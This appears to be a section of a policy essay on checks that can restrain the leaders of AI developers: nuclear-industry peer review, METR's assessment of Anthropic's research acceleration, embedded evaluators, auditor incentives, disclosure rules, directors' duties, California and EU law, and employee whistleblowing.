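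After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Its teams, which include engineers from other plants, spend about two weeks at each site roughly every two years and grade it. The public does not see the grades, but fellow chief executives do, and a bad grade can raise a company's insurance premiums. In *Hostages of Each Other*, his 1994 study of the institute, Joseph Rees explained that the companies cooperate because another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all.

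Rees also described a company that ignored its peers. INPO criticised its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that management was to blame, and the top executives soon left. Peer pressure worked best once a regulator had shown that it would act.

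Nobody can say precisely how much INPO has improved safety. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in its first two decades, but the regulator was also tightening its rules, and every US operator had joined INPO, so there were no non-members to compare with.

AI developers have no equivalent of the plant visits run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and would find it harder to set one up. Most nuclear plants in 1979 belonged to regional monopolies that lost nothing by showing one another their methods. AI developers compete with each other, and an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn methods worth billions of dollars.

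### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI developers have instead begun to invite in outsiders who do not build models. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. The staff time adds up to little more than half a year's work for one person. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

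METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times the earlier rate. The report also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that confidential details could help other developers speed up.

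The remaining evidence is much less precise than the conclusion. It centres on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test results into one score. The index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. From the published data alone, a reader cannot tell whether the pace of progress has doubled or barely changed. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR itself wrote that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

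METR's access still revealed something outsiders could not have discovered. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

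The difference mattered because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed.

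The review came out on 5 November, nearly four months after the date of the models it covered. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, they may have advanced in that time as much as they used to in seven months. A check this slow can correct errors in what was reported, but it will often come too late to affect a decision.

METR has been willing to criticise its host. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey. But Anthropic could refuse METR's individual requests for information, and METR could not delay anything. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the assessment harder to check. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would let elected officials read what the company removed.

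### Evaluators inside the company

External testing usually takes place shortly before a model's release, so it can miss dangers that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside AI developers with the same access as employees. It hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the argument, but the timing of the incident supports the argument.

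Anthropic began giving a METR team this kind of access in October. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

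These terms look stricter than those for the November assessment, under which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Their effect will depend largely on how the company interprets the category covering its models, since evaluators often most need to discuss details of how models work.

Anthropic plans to use evaluators from several organisations, which should make it harder to silence criticism by ending one contract. It requires evaluators to hold no shares in the developer they assess and not to depend on it financially (*An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic, 2026). One of its chosen evaluators is Accenture, a consulting company. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, Anthropic, 2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has more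 reason than a nonprofit to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that banks have those supervisors only because the government requires it, and that companies should not police themselves. He expects that evaluators who earn a fraction of what the Anthropic employees around them earn will end up applying for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron while depending on it for fees. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

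An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports Karpf's worry about money. Factories there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator on a trial at 473 factories. For about half, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In 2013 they reported that these auditors were 80% less likely to falsely say a factory was within the limit, and that the factories polluted less.

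The US government's current plan seems closer to Gujarat's old audit system. In September 2026 the heads of leading developers signed a White House accord that promises internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, although the White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor will have the same reason to please the client as Gujarat's auditors did. Paying auditors from a shared fund and assigning them at random would cost little and remove much of that pressure.

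Auditors need standards as well as better incentives. Anthropic admits that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Without agreed rules like those accountants use to check a company's books, AI evaluators mostly offer expert opinions, and Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opinions whose evidence is secret.

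### Compulsory disclosure

Requiring companies to report information can change their behaviour even when that information is already public. After the Upper Big Branch disaster, Congress required listed companies that own mines to include their safety violations in their financial reports, although anyone could already look these up on the mine regulator's website. Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett compared mines owned by listed companies with other mines before and after the change. In 2017 they reported that the rule reduced safety citations by 11% and injuries by 13%, while output per hour of work fell by about 0.9%.

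This is probably because investors read financial reports and executives have to answer for them. Listed companies may also have reacted more strongly to the disaster, which happened only three months before the law. But the fall in productivity suggests that mines did sacrifice some output for safety.

AI companies have no standard measure of safety comparable to citations or injuries, but the share of computing power that goes to safety could become one. Dean and Larsen want developers to publish how they divide their compute, perhaps every two weeks, after an outside auditor has checked the figures. The figures would first appear in the safety frameworks that California requires and later in financial reports, where false statements have more serious consequences. Dean and Larsen admit that executives could still lie, or that staff could deceive their own leaders. But a chief executive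 who is liable for a figure has a strong reason to check it, which could help correct overconfidence.

### Directors' legal duties

Directors of Delaware corporations must make a good-faith effort to monitor serious risks. For decades, shareholders who sued over this duty almost always lost. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court let one such case, Marchand v. Barnhill, proceed against the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell. The company's contaminated ice cream had killed three people in 2015, and the board had no committee or regular process for discussing food safety. The case later settled for $60 million.

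Two years later, a Delaware court let shareholders sue Boeing's directors over the crashes of two 737 MAX aircraft, which killed 346 people. No board committee had been directly responsible for the safety of Boeing's planes. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to appoint another director with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX during a flight.

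These cases give the board of an AI developer a good reason to set up a safety committee and keep records of its meetings. They do much less to ensure good decisions, because courts mainly ask whether directors had a system for monitoring risk and whether they ignored obvious warnings. Any money recovered goes to the company rather than to the victims. In 2025 Delaware also limited which internal documents shareholders can demand before they sue. Documents like these had revealed the gaps in Blue Bell's oversight.

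Leaders can also choose which state's corporate law governs their company. Musk moved SpaceX's legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Since 2025, Texas has allowed a listed company to bar shareholders with less than 3% of its shares from suing directors on its behalf.

Lawsuits may still restrain leaders who have already faced one. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues found in *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions* that investors were more likely to sue companies with overconfident executives, and that these executives seemed to behave more moderately afterwards. As with the trading losses that Kolasinski and Li studied, this correction comes after the harm has occurred.

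### AI laws in California and Europe

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also describe their use of outside evaluators, but the law does not require them to use any.

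SB 53 does not let the state block a model, and its maximum fine of $1 million is small for a company like Anthropic, whose revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026. Stelling and colleagues say it also remains unclear what counts as violating a framework. The law's main effect is probably to let journalists, investors and prosecutors compare what a company does with what it promised in writing.

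Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by following a code of practice. Signatories must make a board committee or another suitable body responsible for overseeing risk, and particular executives responsible for managing it. A senior person such as a chief risk officer must support and monitor that work, and someone such as a chief auditor must check it independently. The code also requires outside evaluation of models in many cases.

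The duties for these developers have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model and restrict its sale in the EU. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For a developer with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $900 million.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the law's requirements. No one yet knows how well these rules restrain leaders, because the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

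### Employees who object

Employees often know about a danger before anyone outside does. In a 2010 study of 216 alleged frauds that came to light at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales reported that employees had revealed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the federal securities regulator 7%. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed.

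Financial rewards made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. Someone who exposes fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers, and many such cases concern health care. Employees revealed 41% of frauds in health care and only 14% in other industries.

SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff who work on safety risks and report a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. But the law offers no reward for reporting, and its strongest protections do not cover an engineer outside safety work who notices a problem.

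Fear of losing company shares can keep people quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated his shares were worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists revealed it.

A public resignation like Coxon's can warn outsiders, but it also removes a worried person from the company and ends their access to new information. Collective action avoids this problem. In the studies discussed earlier, strong unions weakened the effect of overconfident leaders on injuries, but few AI researchers belong to a union. Their power comes mainly from rivals wanting to hire them, which gives a small group of senior staff more influence than most unions have. That influence will shrink if AI takes over more of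 their work.

### How the checks compare

The table applies the three tests to each check as it exists at AI developers now or, if they have no equivalent, in other industries.

| Check | Has its own information? | Can stop a decision? | Can the leader remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent directors | Little, mostly from management | Yes | Only with control of their seats |
| Risk officer | Yes | Only with a formal veto | Usually |
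| Invited evaluators, such as METR | Yes, but the company can withhold some | No | Yes |
| Peer review, as at nuclear plants | Yes | No, but it can alert the board | Not easily |
| Regulator with inspectors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compulsory disclosure | No, the company supplies it | No | No |
| Shareholder lawsuits | Only afterwards | Rarely | No, but the company can change states |
| Employees | Yes | Only if many refuse together | One at a time |

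The most important check depends on what is wrong with the leader. Better evidence from METR might be enough to restrain a leader like Carla, but only someone with the power to block a decision could stop one like Ben. Outsiders rarely know which kind of leader they face, which is a reason to want both kinds of check.

A founder with most of the votes can replace directors, and can usually remove a risk officer or end invited evaluators' access. Regulators, disclosure laws and courts can still constrain such a founder because their power comes from the state. Employees remain a partial check, since the founder's votes can't stop researchers from leaving. Regulators are the only check that passes all three tests, but the United States has none with the power to inspect frontier models and block their release. The European Commission comes closest, but it can only keep a model out of Europe.

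### Could a check silence a cautious leader?

Some checks push leaders towards taking more risk. *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance* presents a mathematical model in which a board trying to maximize shareholder value is more likely to promote an overconfident manager than a rational one. In a hypothetical example that shows why, ten careful managers each earn the company $10 million, while ten overconfident ones each take a gamble that pays $20 million or nothing, with equal chances. About five of the gamblers will finish ahead of every careful manager, and the board will choose the next chief executive from among those five.

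The board in the model also fires chief executives who are extremely overconfident or extremely timid. This makes sense when both kinds lose money for shareholders. But if most of the damage from an AI disaster would fall on other people, a leader who delays an AI model to prevent one could look timid to a board that counts only profits. Strengthening such a board would restrain worried leaders as well as reckless ones.

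Shareholder lawsuits and votes carry the same danger, and employees who are waiting to sell their shares may also resist a long delay. Inspectors, safety committees and risk officers with a veto threaten a cautious leader less because they can block a release but cannot order one. They can still waste a safety team's time on paperwork or the wrong risk.

Developers could make their existing checks more effective by connecting them. METR has information about Anthropic's models but cannot stop a release. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release, but it depends heavily on Altman's staff for information. Evaluators could give their full, unredacted findings to a body that can block a release and that the chief executive cannot dismiss. The people responsible for restraining the company's leader would then see those findings, and the company could still keep its secrets from competitors.
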